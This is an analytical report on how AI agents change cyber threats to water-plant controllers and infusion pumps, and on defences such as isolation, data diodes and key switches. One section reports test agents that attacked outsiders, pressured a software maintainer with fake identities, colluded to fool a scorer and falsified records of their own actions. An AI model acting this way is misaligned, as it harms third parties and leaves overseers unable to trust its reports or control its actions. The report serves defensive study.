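Dragos has also tried to calm fears about fully autonomous attacks, saying in its account of Monterrey that it had not seen AI carry one out on industrial systems and that the models available then gave attackers no new industrial capabilities. That judgement was based on attacks investigators had seen, and models have since improved. The Monterrey attacker used GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude from the winter of 2025–26, both of which came well before the models that broke through AISI's hardest range.

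### Cases that nobody would notice

Check Point Research found that every AI-assisted operation in its spring 2026 review was discovered because the attacker made a security mistake or an AI company spotted the misuse. None of the victims' defences revealed that AI was involved. Commands from an AI model look much like those of a skilled person, so a utility might detect an intrusion without realising that a model carried it out.

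An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private computer and secured their own servers could avoid both kinds of discovery. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers who use commercial models. These cases show what AI has done in a few intrusions, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total number of intrusions that used AI.

An attacker's use of AI is likely to be harder to detect on medical devices than on industrial controllers. Many medical devices keep records too poor to show whether anyone tampered with the device, let alone whether a person or an AI model chose the commands. The attackers in the Mexican campaign took patient files, but the accounts of it cited here do not describe any attack on a medical device.

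## How do autonomous agents change the threat model?

Manufacturers and plant owners have long assumed that a dangerous attack on a device requires skilled people who intend harm and have months to study one site. The tests and intrusions of 2026 weaken some parts of this assumption more than others. The best evidence is that obscure equipment deters attackers less than it did and that attackers can recover quickly from mistakes. There is much less evidence that an agent can enable an unskilled person to control the physical effects of an attack.

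Agents also create risks that involve no attacker. In July 2026, agents being tested at two organisations exceeded the limits of their tasks and acted against outsiders. Plant owners are also connecting AI to equipment themselves.

### The conventional threat model

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) sets out the usual view of industrial attacks, in which an attacker needs a hacker's skills to get in and an engineer's knowledge to do anything precise afterwards. The PLC column in this table largely follows that account. The pump column covers the same questions for a Wi-Fi infusion pump, based on the Symbiq case and the FDA's guidance.

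| Question | Infusion pump | Water-plant PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack? | A criminal after money, or someone who wants to hurt a patient | A state-backed or political group |
| With what means? | Specialist knowledge of that model of pump | Hacking skill plus knowledge of the plant |
| By what route? | The hospital network, the pump server or physical access | The office network, a contractor's connection or the open internet |
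| To what effect? | A wrong, late or missed dose | A stopped pump, false readings or damaged equipment |
| What makes it difficult? | Dosing limits, alarms and staff at the bedside | Obscure protocols, a layout unique to the site and mechanical safeguards |

Agents mostly change who can attack medical devices and industrial controllers, and with what means. They change little about the routes of attack. The FDA already tells manufacturers to assume that an attacker is on the hospital's network, and many PLCs were on the open internet before agents existed.

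Cary and Cebul called the unique layout of each plant "a natural barrier to reproducing cyber attacks at multiple sites". Two factories that make the same product for the same company may have very different control systems. The components vary less, since ten companies held 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019. An attacker who learns one common PLC can reuse that knowledge at other plants, but still has to find out what each PLC controls.

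### Five assumptions revised

| Assumption | Conventional version | Revised version | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | An attack needs experts in both hacking and engineering | One person with an agent may reach weakly protected equipment | Strong for moving through networks, weak for new PLC exploits |
| Obscure equipment | Few attackers will bother to learn an unusual device | An agent can quickly learn a device that has public documentation | Fairly strong for industrial equipment, indirect for infusion pumps |
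| Sites attacked at once | Tailored attacks hit one or a few sites | The number of skilled people no longer sets the limit | Moderate, with no confirmed case on controllers |
| Speed of adaptation | A failed step costs the attacker days or weeks | A failed step may cost minutes or hours | Strong in laboratories, limited in real intrusions |
| Human intent | Someone means to cause harm | An agent may cause harm while pursuing another goal | Two well-documented incidents, both on IT systems |

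Some evidence from real attacks now supports the test results on how much skill attackers need. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can carry out every stage of an intrusion into a real network alone. Medairy and Turner (2026), in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, quote research by OALABS on an attacker who often gave Claude "only vague, low-skill prompts" and let it work out the rest. The OALABS case is more direct evidence about skill than a laboratory test, because nobody chose the prompts to make a point. But it reaches the public second-hand, through a company that sells security services, and the quoted passage does not mention industrial equipment.

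OpenAI has also changed its assessment. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. The judgement was precautionary, based on early tests, and covered computer systems in general.

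ZionSiphon, the malware that could not work, is the main counterevidence. It suggests that AI helps beginners much less when they have no live system to test on.

The case against relying on obscurity is stronger. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says some industrial systems may have only a dozen copies in the world. Learning such a system used to be a poor use of an attacker's time. Wieczorek now puts the cost at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM [large language model]". That figure is far too low for difficult work. Forescout's experiment cost far more and still needed an expert. It used the kind of PLC found at water utilities, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026). Wieczorek's figure is more realistic for looking up what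 an unfamiliar product does, which Claude did unprompted in Monterrey.

Agents can also help defenders of rare equipment by making expertise less expensive. Wieczorek argues that agents could write protections for those dozen systems, work that no security company would have found worthwhile. This would help owners who have someone to install and check the protections.

The number of sites is harder to judge. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the supply of human operators has limited cyber operations. It cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of an operation. If that share measured the group's working time, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. The gain is probably smaller, because the decisions left to people may be the slowest part.

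Investigators have not established any use of AI in the summer attacks on American water systems, which suggests that simple disruption does not require it. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, expects AI mainly to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks. The more serious change would be AI tailoring a separate attack to each of 100 plants, but there is no confirmed case of this.

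Speed matters because defenders have often benefited from attackers' mistakes. The Triton attackers' accidental shutdowns, for example, gave the plant two chances to find them. By contrast, Pogorelec reported that a single run in Booz Allen's laboratory combined research, exploit writing and troubleshooting that would once have taken several specialists days.

Few owners can respond at that pace. Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial organisations with good monitoring took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware, compared with 42 days across the industry. Lee's company, Dragos, sells such monitoring, and well-monitored companies probably have better security in other ways too. Even five days is far longer than the 16 minutes that one model needed in Booz Allen's laboratory.

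### Does physical damage still take knowledge of the plant?

Reaching a controller is easier than making it produce a chosen physical effect, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how the plant works, known as process comprehension. Cary and Cebul found that past attackers had spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. Some safeguards, such as a mechanical pressure-relief valve, have no network connection, so an attacker cannot switch them off by hacking.

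The behaviour of state-backed groups supports this view. Lee writes that a group Dragos calls Kamacite spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. These are the repeated cycles in which a controller takes readings and makes adjustments. Electrum, the group Dragos blames for the Ukrainian blackouts, has worked on Ukrainian targets for a decade. Well-funded groups probably wouldn't spend so long on this if they had a shortcut, although much of that work predates current AI models.

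The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer makes a more general version of this argument, which he calls the subversive trilemma. An attacker who gains in one of speed, intensity or control tends to lose on the other two. The contrast between Stuxnet and the July attacks on water systems fits this pattern well.

Others expect AI to remove the obstacle. Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consulting company Accenture, told Alspach that someone who knows nothing about OT could use the new models to do "very dangerous things". Harry Thomas of Frenos said attackers can now get knowledge from AI that they might once have needed from an engineer. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Maschmeyer, arguing that the trade-off comes from the limits of human teams, such as how fast analysts can study targets and how many campaigns they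 can run at once, and that AI agents do not share those limits.

Bahrami and colleagues write about wars between states, and several of them work for companies that build AI for hacking or defence. Neither they nor the experts Alspach interviewed describe an attacker without engineering knowledge who used AI to cause a chosen physical effect. Their prediction may be right, but the public cases do not yet confirm it.

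How much an agent helps an attacker depends largely on where knowledge of the plant is kept. A model may already know general engineering, and it could help interpret a plant's private files if someone stole them. To learn anything the staff never wrote down, an agent would have to observe the plant or experiment on it, and neither can go faster than the plant runs. If a tank takes six hours to fill, an agent needs six hours to see it fill. An experiment that goes wrong may also alert the staff. In 2014, malware that was only collecting information reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant.

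The objection therefore still holds for lasting, deliberate damage at a plant with independent safeguards. A town whose attacker would be satisfied with any disruption can take little reassurance from it. The objection is also weaker where a plant's files are easy to steal, so protecting those files matters more than it used to. Cary and Cebul recommended guarding the data historian, the database that stores a plant's past readings, for much the same reason.

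Their forecast about who would benefit has proved less accurate. In 2020 they expected machine learning to help advanced attackers and do little for less sophisticated ones. They were thinking of models trained on data from a particular plant, which only a patient and skilled group could collect. General language models have since helped a data thief in Monterrey recognise industrial equipment. They still seem right that advanced attackers would benefit, because an established group has the access and time to check a model's output for mistakes.

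The argument about process knowledge applies less well to infusion pumps, because a given model does the same documented job in every hospital, whereas every waterworks is different. A pump's protection has to come from dosing limits, alarms, checks on who sent a command, and staff who can see the patient. A manufacturer whose threat model assumed that attackers don't know how the pump works would be relying on the weakest of the old assumptions.

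### Agents that exceed their task

The two incidents of July 2026 affected people, software projects and an online platform, not medical devices or industrial controllers. They matter here because the agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

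Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to other settings, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

AISI had made the behaviour more likely. Mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means, and AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

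OpenAI's incident was much larger. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to write exploits, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

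METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them for the work, but it set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the report. They also needed AI agents, which were often unreliable, to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The counts are approximate, but errors in them are unlikely to change the overall picture.

For something similar to happen to a pump or a PLC, an agent would first need a connection to it. A test agent with open internet access could reach an exposed controller just as a human intruder could. In AISI's case, a person's judgement stopped the malicious code, but many controllers accept commands from anyone. An agent can damage equipment without anyone intending it, as Claude did when it disabled a PLC in Forescout's laboratory, although the researchers had given Claude access to that PLC. There is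 no public case of an agent straying from its task and damaging a device in use, and two incidents are too few to say how likely that is.

The industry classifies threats using the security levels in IEC 62443, which assume that skilled attackers act deliberately. An agent that exceeds its task may have an expert's skill but no intention of harming the plant. An owner who chose the lowest level because nobody would want to attack a small pumping station could therefore be underprepared.

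METR's findings also affect how investigators would reconstruct an accident. The agents investigated how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. Many medical devices and controllers already keep poor records. If an agent has worked near one, the agent's account of what it did may be unreliable, so the owner would need a separate log that the agent cannot change.

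Testers can reduce the risk by limiting what their agents can do. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. OpenAI announced similar restrictions for Astra, which it said had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. These measures protect outsiders only from organisations that adopt them. A utility that hires a contractor to test its security with an agent would have to ask for the same limits in the contract.

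### AI that owners connect themselves

An agent does not have to break into a plant if the owner has already connected the agent to its controls. Lee reports that manufacturers, electricity companies and others are moving AI from an advisory role into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

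CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main official advice on the subject. Nine agencies from seven countries published this voluntary guidance in December. They advise owners to check first whether an established tool would do the job. They also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can give plausible but false answers.

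The agencies are less concerned about narrower uses. They give the example of a system that uses sensor readings to predict a generator failure 30 days ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, but the generator keeps running. An agent that could change the generator's settings would pose a very different risk.

The agencies' most useful recommendation is that the plant send data out to the AI system and give the system no standing connection back in. If the AI makes a mistake, or someone manipulates it, it can give bad advice but cannot operate the equipment. This also limits the harm from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The data still needs protection. The agencies warn that network diagrams, control logic and safety information stay valuable to attackers for years, and they advise owners to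 avoid sharing sensitive data with models that outsiders host. An owner who uploaded a plant's drawings to get help with maintenance might be giving away the process knowledge that still protects the plant.

Where AI controls equipment, the agencies want a person involved in the decisions, but they acknowledge that a problem may escalate before an operator notices it. They also want the plant to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, but staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. Braham could have been without water for much longer if its workers had not been able to run the pump by hand.

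Owners may also acquire AI without planning to, because some industrial devices now come with it built in. The built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. The agencies suggest that owners ask the vendor how the product uses AI, whether it can run without that connection, and whether they can switch the AI off, though a small utility may not know to ask these questions.

The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the guidance could help them use AI in building systems, including energy control, ventilation and life safety. If a hospital connected an agent to its infusion pump server after buying the pumps, the manufacturer's threat model might not cover that connection, and the FDA would not have reviewed it. The hospital would then be responsible for a risk that only the manufacturer could fully assess.

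More general advice followed on 1 May 2026, when the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published their first joint security guidance on AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). When announcing it, CISA (2026) listed risks including agents gaining more access than their owners intended, unexpected behaviour, and uncertainty over who is accountable. The Hugging Face attack two months later involved at least the first two of these.

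Utilities can also test a model before they rely on it. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, a platform that subjects AI models used in energy operations to simulated attacks. The platform estimates how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, so a utility can compare products. The tests focus on deliberate manipulation, so a good result would not show that an agent stays within its task when nobody is attacking it.

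Keeping AI away from equipment may also deprive defenders of a tool they need. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, calls on the US government to support AI-based defence in OT. It draws on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry, government and the security community. A defensive agent that only watches traffic fits easily within the December 2025 guidance. An agent that can disconnect a controller by itself might stop an intruder in seconds, but it could also shut down a pump because of a false alarm.

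## Does isolating devices still protect them?

Isolation still protects a device from an AI agent if it leaves the agent no route to the device. Isolation that only makes the route longer or harder protects less than it used to, because agents work through obstacles faster than most human intruders. Most plants and hospitals rely on both kinds of isolation.

The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers refers owners to earlier guidance, including two general guides to protecting industrial equipment. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* is a short list of five protections. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, is longer and more demanding.

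The first measure below stops the simplest attacks, and the last ones are limits that work even if an attacker controls the whole network.

### Taking devices off the internet

If a controller can't be reached from the internet, even a highly skilled attacker there must first get into something else, such as the office network or a contractor's laptop. Isolating controllers this way would have stopped the typical attack on American water systems in July 2026, and it works equally well against people and AI agents.

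The main drawback of isolating devices is that staff have to visit the site or set up a more secure connection. The NCSC recommends writing down the case for each connection, including who is responsible for it and whether the plant could run without it.

Isolation usually fails because the owner has missed a connection. Contractors' cellular modems caused much of the trouble in July. The NCSC says an unsecured radio link may also be missing from a plant's network diagrams. People can also carry an attack inside, as someone probably did with Stuxnet on a removable drive.

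Owners may get no warning that an attacker has found their controllers. The attackers in the August advisory looked up controllers in existing internet scanning services. *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy 1898 & Co., points out that this search sends no traffic to the controller, so the owner has nothing to detect. NCSC therefore advises owners to search for their own equipment in the same way and to treat anything they find as at risk. The search would need to include their contractors' connections, because a modem on a phone company's network may not use any of the owner's internet addresses.

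### How many controllers are still exposed?

Censys scans the internet for services that industrial equipment uses. Its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 industrial hosts (devices and computers) exposed worldwide in early 2026, more than 40,000 of them in the United States.

*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports a higher figure from the security company Bitsight, about 180,000 internet addresses a month during 2025. Bitsight counted each address that responded using one of 15 industrial protocols. Industrial devices often change addresses, so Bitsight can count one device more than once in a month. Two protocols accounted for about half of the total, and one of them is mainly used to control heating and other systems in commercial buildings. Neither figure is therefore a count of exposed waterworks or power stations.

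Counts for a single brand are also hard to compare. Security Affairs reports that Censys found 5,219 exposed hosts with controllers from Rockwell Automation, whose equipment the July attackers targeted. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* says that published counts of these controllers differ because of at least four unstated choices of method.

The trend in exposure is clearer than the total number of exposed devices. Censys found about 4% more exposed hosts than in 2024. On the 13 protocols that Bitsight followed in both years, exposure peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000 addresses a month. In *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, Geller (2026) summarises the Censys findings as showing that disclosures and hacking campaigns have barely reduced the amount of important infrastructure online.

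Publicity may have helped a little with particular products. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four kinds of equipment that Iranian groups had targeted or shown interest in. Exposure of all four fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by as much as 30.9% for one of them. Unitronics controllers, the brand in the Aliquippa attack, had the smallest drop, 2.8%, even though owners had had more than two years to respond to that attack.

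EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) also warned water utilities to limit their controllers' exposure, replace default passwords and block remote changes to programs. EPA issued it in March, more than four months before the Minnesota attacks.

Some owners probably never receive these warnings. About 70% of the exposed hosts in the Censys count are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often name the phone company instead of the utility. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may be able to contact only the phone company, which has no authority over the controller's settings.

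Europe's share of exposed hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Based on Censys's totals, its count fell from roughly 47,000 to 43,000, while the rest of the world gained about 9,000. Censys suggests that rules such as NIS2 may have contributed but says it cannot establish the cause from its data. France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85% of the decline, so a few national efforts or changes by phone companies could also explain it.

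Both worldwide counts cover industrial equipment, not medical devices. Even a count of internet-facing infusion pumps would miss most of the risk, because an attacker would normally reach a pump through the hospital's network.

### Controlling remote access

Many small sites need some remote access, because the engineer who understands the controller may work for a contractor two hours away. The NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which the engineer logs in to an intermediary computer on a buffer network between the plant and the outside, and that computer relays the session to the controller. The plant's side starts every connection, so its equipment never has to accept incoming connections from outside.

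NCSC also recommends opening the connection only when someone needs it. If a contractor works on a controller for one hour a month, the link can stay off more than 99.8% of the time. The drawback is that staff have to switch it on, perhaps at night during a fault. Plants can keep an emergency account that bypasses the usual checks, but NCSC says any attempt to use it should trigger the highest level of alarm.

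Past failures mostly involved missing basic protections. A second login check might have helped both the Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 and the Polish wind and solar farms. In Monterrey, by contrast, the gateway had only a single password, but Claude failed to guess it.

A phishing-resistant second login check, such as a physical security key, does not get weaker because an agent makes more guesses. The broker's protection is less certain because it is software that can be reached from outside, and GPT-6 Astra has found new flaws in several widely used products. An owner who installs a broker but neglects it may be giving an agent a way in.

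Contractors are another uncertainty. 1898 & Co. advises owners to get written confirmation that a contractor has secured its access, and to treat its assurances as unproven until someone checks them.

### Segmentation

Segmentation limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. The NCSC's minimum is a set of fixed rules on which machines may exchange messages between zones. A stricter version would let a sensor exchange messages only with its own controller. Some firewalls can also read industrial messages, so they can allow a request for a tank level but block a command to change it.

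To isolate devices, engineers need an accurate list of every legitimate connection. If they leave one out, the isolation rules could block an alarm or interrupt the process. They also have to revise the list whenever the plant changes. A firewall that inspects encrypted messages has to decrypt them, so anyone who takes it over may be able to read or alter them.

Segmentation has a poor record against determined attackers. The groups behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout and the Triton malware both crossed from an office network into the control systems, and an AI model in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control zone in minutes. A gateway in that laboratory had trusted connections to many industrial devices, and NCSC warns that such equipment is especially valuable to attackers. AISI's Zero Energy range had stronger security but nobody watching for intruders, and it did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra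 either.

A segmented network still has to permit some connections for the plant to work. An intruder who takes over a machine at one end of such a connection can use the connection to reach the other end. Finding the right machine used to take a patient, skilled person, but agents can now do it. Segmentation has therefore probably lost the most value of the measures discussed here.

Isolating devices is still worthwhile. An attacker with a contractor's stolen password can reach one zone instead of the whole plant, which gives staff more time to respond if they are monitoring the network. Control networks are easier to monitor than office networks because their traffic is repetitive. The NSA and its partners suggest looking for changes outside maintenance periods, activity at odd hours and connections from computers that engineers don't normally use.

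The attackers in the August advisory disguised their scripts as monitoring software. According to 1898 & Co., the resulting traffic looks like ordinary engineering work and can be identified only by its context, such as which computer sent it and when. A controller without a password also never records a failed login, the consultancy notes, so the absence of alarms doesn't rule out an intrusion.

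NCSC regards segmentation as a temporary measure for equipment that no longer receives updates, and tells owners to set a date for replacement. Many owners treat segmentation as permanent, which is understandable when installing a new controller means stopping the plant.

### One-way gateways

A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. At a water plant, it could send tank levels from the control network to a copy of the records that office staff can consult. Staff could not send anything back to the controller through the diode, and neither could an AI agent, however skilled or persistent, because the hardware has no return path.

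Because a diode only lets data out, an operator at a distant control centre cannot use it to change a setpoint, and a contractor cannot use it to repair a fault. Updates have to arrive another way, perhaps on a removable drive, which brings back the risk that Stuxnet exploited. A diode therefore suits a plant with staff on site better than an unattended pumping station.

Owners can undo the protection without realising it. Some one-way links depend on software settings that someone can reverse by mistake. An owner might also install two diodes, one in each direction. NCSC advises against this design, which restores two-way traffic and relies on software to manage the exchange and handle incoming data. A forgotten modem elsewhere in the plant would also bypass the diode.

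None of the attacks described earlier is known to have passed backwards through a diode. That is only weak evidence that diodes are reliable, since few of the victims are likely to have had one.

### Switches that block reprogramming

Many PLCs have a key switch like those on the Saudi plant's safety controllers. When the key is in the running position, the switch blocks changes to the program, settings and firmware. After the July attacks, the FBI and EPA advised keeping the key in that position and turning it only for an update.

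Someone then has to go to the cabinet for every change. Many owners leave the key in the remote or programming position to avoid the trip, and the Triton attackers benefited from a switch left that way.

Turning the key to the running position locks in whatever program the controller has, including one that an intruder has altered, so the FBI tells owners to check the program first. They should also check their backups, since a backup made after the intrusion may contain the same changes.

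A physical key switch protects a controller regardless of the attacker's skill, because an agent cannot turn a metal key over a network. Some controllers have a software switch instead, and an intruder with enough access might be able to change it. The key switch also does not block ordinary commands. An operator has to be able to raise the target level in a tank while the controller is running, so an intruder who had taken over the operator's screen could raise it too.

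### Safety systems and mechanical limits

A separate safety system should shut a process down even if an attacker controls the ordinary PLC. But most modern safety systems are computers too. The Triton attackers reached one through an engineer's workstation, and the August advisory lists safety controllers among the targeted devices. A safety system on a shared network gives much less protection than one with its own wiring and its physical key switch set to run.

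Mechanical limits are stronger because they contain no software. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, whatever the controller is doing. An overflow pipe stops the liquid in a tank from rising past a certain level. A small enough chemical pump cannot deliver a dangerous dose, even if commanded to. An attacker would have to visit the plant to defeat these limits, however much AI models improve.

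Mechanical limits also have drawbacks. A limit has to allow for the plant's greatest legitimate need, so it may still allow some harm on an ordinary day. Valves stick if nobody maintains them. Mechanical limits also don't keep the service running when they prevent a dangerous state, so a town could avoid a burst pipe and still have no water.

Small waterworks should know which of their protections work independently of the PLC. According to the July update to the Iranian advisory, the attackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns that ran inside the PLC. That would disable a high-level alarm but not an overflow pipe, which doesn't need the PLC to work.

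### A water-plant controller and an infusion pump

The same measures fit the two devices very differently.

| Measure | Water-plant PLC | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Off the internet | Practical at most sites if staff can visit or use a secure gateway | Practical for the pump, though its server may need outside support |
| Controlled remote access | The contractor connects through a broker, only when needed | The manufacturer's technicians can reach the server but not the pumps |
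| Segmentation | Only the operator's and engineers' computers can send commands | Pumps exchange messages only with their server |
| One-way gateway | Works if the office only needs readings | Fits badly, because the pump receives drug limits and sends back records |
| Physical switch | Key in the running position | No direct equivalent, but a nurse can confirm each remotely sent dose at the bedside |
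| Independent limit | Relief valve, overflow pipe or a suitably small chemical pump | The amount of drug in the bag, and staff watching the patient |

The PLC can work without most of its network. It needs a sensor, a pump and a target level, and a town could leave it alone for weeks if somebody checked the tank. Its owner can therefore use the strongest isolation measures, though they require travel and staff time.

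An infusion pump can also run without a network, but staff then have to update each pump's drug library by hand, as in the Symbiq case. In a hospital with thousands of pumps, typing errors during these updates might hurt more patients than an attack that nobody has yet seen.

As a compromise, a hospital could connect its pumps only when it has a new drug library to send. The drug limits in the library change much less often than doses, so the pumps could spend most of their time offline. This would not work in a hospital that sends prescriptions to pumps automatically or relies on live records from them.

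The pump server would need the most protection, because it can change the limits on every pump. Segmentation does little against an intruder who has already taken over the server, since the pumps have to accept its messages. Each pump could check a digital signature on the drug library, but this would help only if the signing key were kept off the server. The NCSC recommends that no single system or person have complete control of a critical function. A hospital could apply this by having a pharmacist approve and sign each library on a separate computer. An agent that controlled the server could then delay a library but not forge one.

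The protection in the last row of the table is also weaker for the pump. The pump cannot deliver more than the bag contains, but a bag of a powerful painkiller may hold several times a safe dose. The patient depends on the pump's own limits and alarms, and on a nurse noticing in time.

### Running equipment by hand

If every other measure fails, people can try to run the process themselves. CISA lists manual operation last among its five primary mitigations and tells owners to test it regularly, along with their backups and standby equipment. Whether this works does not depend on the attacker's skill, as long as the hand controls bypass the compromised computer, which a "manual" button on that computer's screen would not do.

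The public record gives no firm limit on how long manual operation can last. The longest case described here was in Ukraine, where the electricity companies lacked full remote control for months after the 2015 attack. They were large companies with crews who knew how to work the breakers.

Braham recovered much faster. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Residents did not lose service because the water tower usually holds about two days' supply.

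In Plymouth, attackers compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. The city disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand until it had resolved the breach. Lift stations are harder to leave unattended than full water towers because sewage keeps arriving and most stations have little room to store it.

Staffing is likely to be the limiting factor in a small town. Keeping one person at a plant around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the full-time work of more than four people, and Braham's public works department has two people. Braham could still manage for some time, because someone who fills the tower once a day does not need to stay all night. A plant that adjusts chemical doses continuously would run short of staff much sooner.

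Recovery also depends on preparation. After the July attacks, CISA told owners to keep a clean copy of each controller's program in case an intruder changed the password and locked them out. NCSC recommends a written plan for cutting a site off, which should cover, for example, whether the contractor will come in person when remote support stops. A site with a simple network may have to cut every outside link, while one with a better-designed network can block a single contractor or keep sending readings out through a data diode.

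In hospitals, nurses already set doses on the infusion pump's own screen, so losing the pump network for a day or two is an inconvenience. Losing the rest of the hospital's computers is far worse, as suggested by the higher death rate among Medicare patients during ransomware attacks. Manual operation keeps a hospital open, but it should not be the main plan.

### Is the older advice enough?

The NSA and its partners wrote in August that AI lets attackers develop tools faster and adapt to defences, but they recommended familiar measures: listing the controllers, patching them, taking them off the internet, restricting access, segmenting the network and monitoring it. They also told every PLC owner to follow CISA's primary mitigations. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies had issued those mitigations against unsophisticated attackers using basic techniques.

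The attackers used AI to write scripts to exploit openings that already existed, and closing an opening stops such a script whether a person or an AI wrote it. A new kind of defence would do little to protect a town whose controller is still online with its default password.

The old advice to isolate them is still sound for exposed controllers, but it is hard to get owners to follow it. Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants the government to do more than publish bulletins. She proposes a binding directive on basic controls and renewed grants for small towns. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal" and called for at least $3 billion in new grant funding, some of it to pay for new controls, mechanical safety devices and practice in manual operation. The number of exposed controllers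 has stayed about the same despite repeated warnings, which supports both proposals.

The advice is less adequate for owners who already follow it. In 2022, CISA and the NSA wrote that traditional ways of securing industrial systems did not sufficiently address current threats. Since then, agents have crossed segmented test networks in minutes or hours. NCSC's principles go further than the primary mitigations, particularly on one-way links, brokered access and isolation plans, but NCSC describes them as goals rather than minimum requirements. An owner with limited money could reasonably start with the easier items and never reach the ones that best resist an agent.

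The guidance also barely covers how fast defenders need to be. Monitoring helps only if someone cuts the connection before the intruder reaches the controller. Even well-monitored industrial companies have taken days on average to contain ransomware, which would be far too slow against an agent that reaches the controls in minutes. Owners could have testers run an agent against a copy of their network, and time how long the agent takes to reach the controls and how long defenders take to cut it off. If the agent is much faster, money for more firewalls would probably be better spent on a data diode, a key switch or a relief valve, which work just as well without monitoring.

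## Can patching keep up?

Isolating a device protects it while its owner waits for a fix, which often takes months. Attackers may need only days to start using a new flaw. AI can help find flaws and write fixes faster, but it does little to shorten the slowest steps, such as safety testing and finding a time when no patient needs the device.

### From discovery to installation

After a researcher privately reports a flaw, the manufacturer confirms it, writes a fix, and validates the fix by testing that the device still works safely with the new software. Once the fix is public, the owner has to learn that it exists, decide whether to install it, and take the device out of use during installation.

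NHS Digital's *Guidance on protecting connected medical devices* warns hospitals that a manufacturer may need three months or longer just to confirm that a newly released security update is safe for its device.

The best evidence on the later steps comes from interviews. For *Patching Up* (2025), Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device manufacturers, and collected details of 25 device updates. *Security by Expectation* (Kustosch, 2026) reports that the manufacturers aimed to release a package of updates every three or six months. Hospitals installed updates on some devices almost every quarter and on others only once every couple of years.

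One organisation took six months to update 200 ECG machines. Technicians in the study needed physical access to the device for every installation, often to plug in a USB stick. Sometimes they had to find the device first, because infusion pumps and bedside monitors move between wards and the hospital's network does not show their location.

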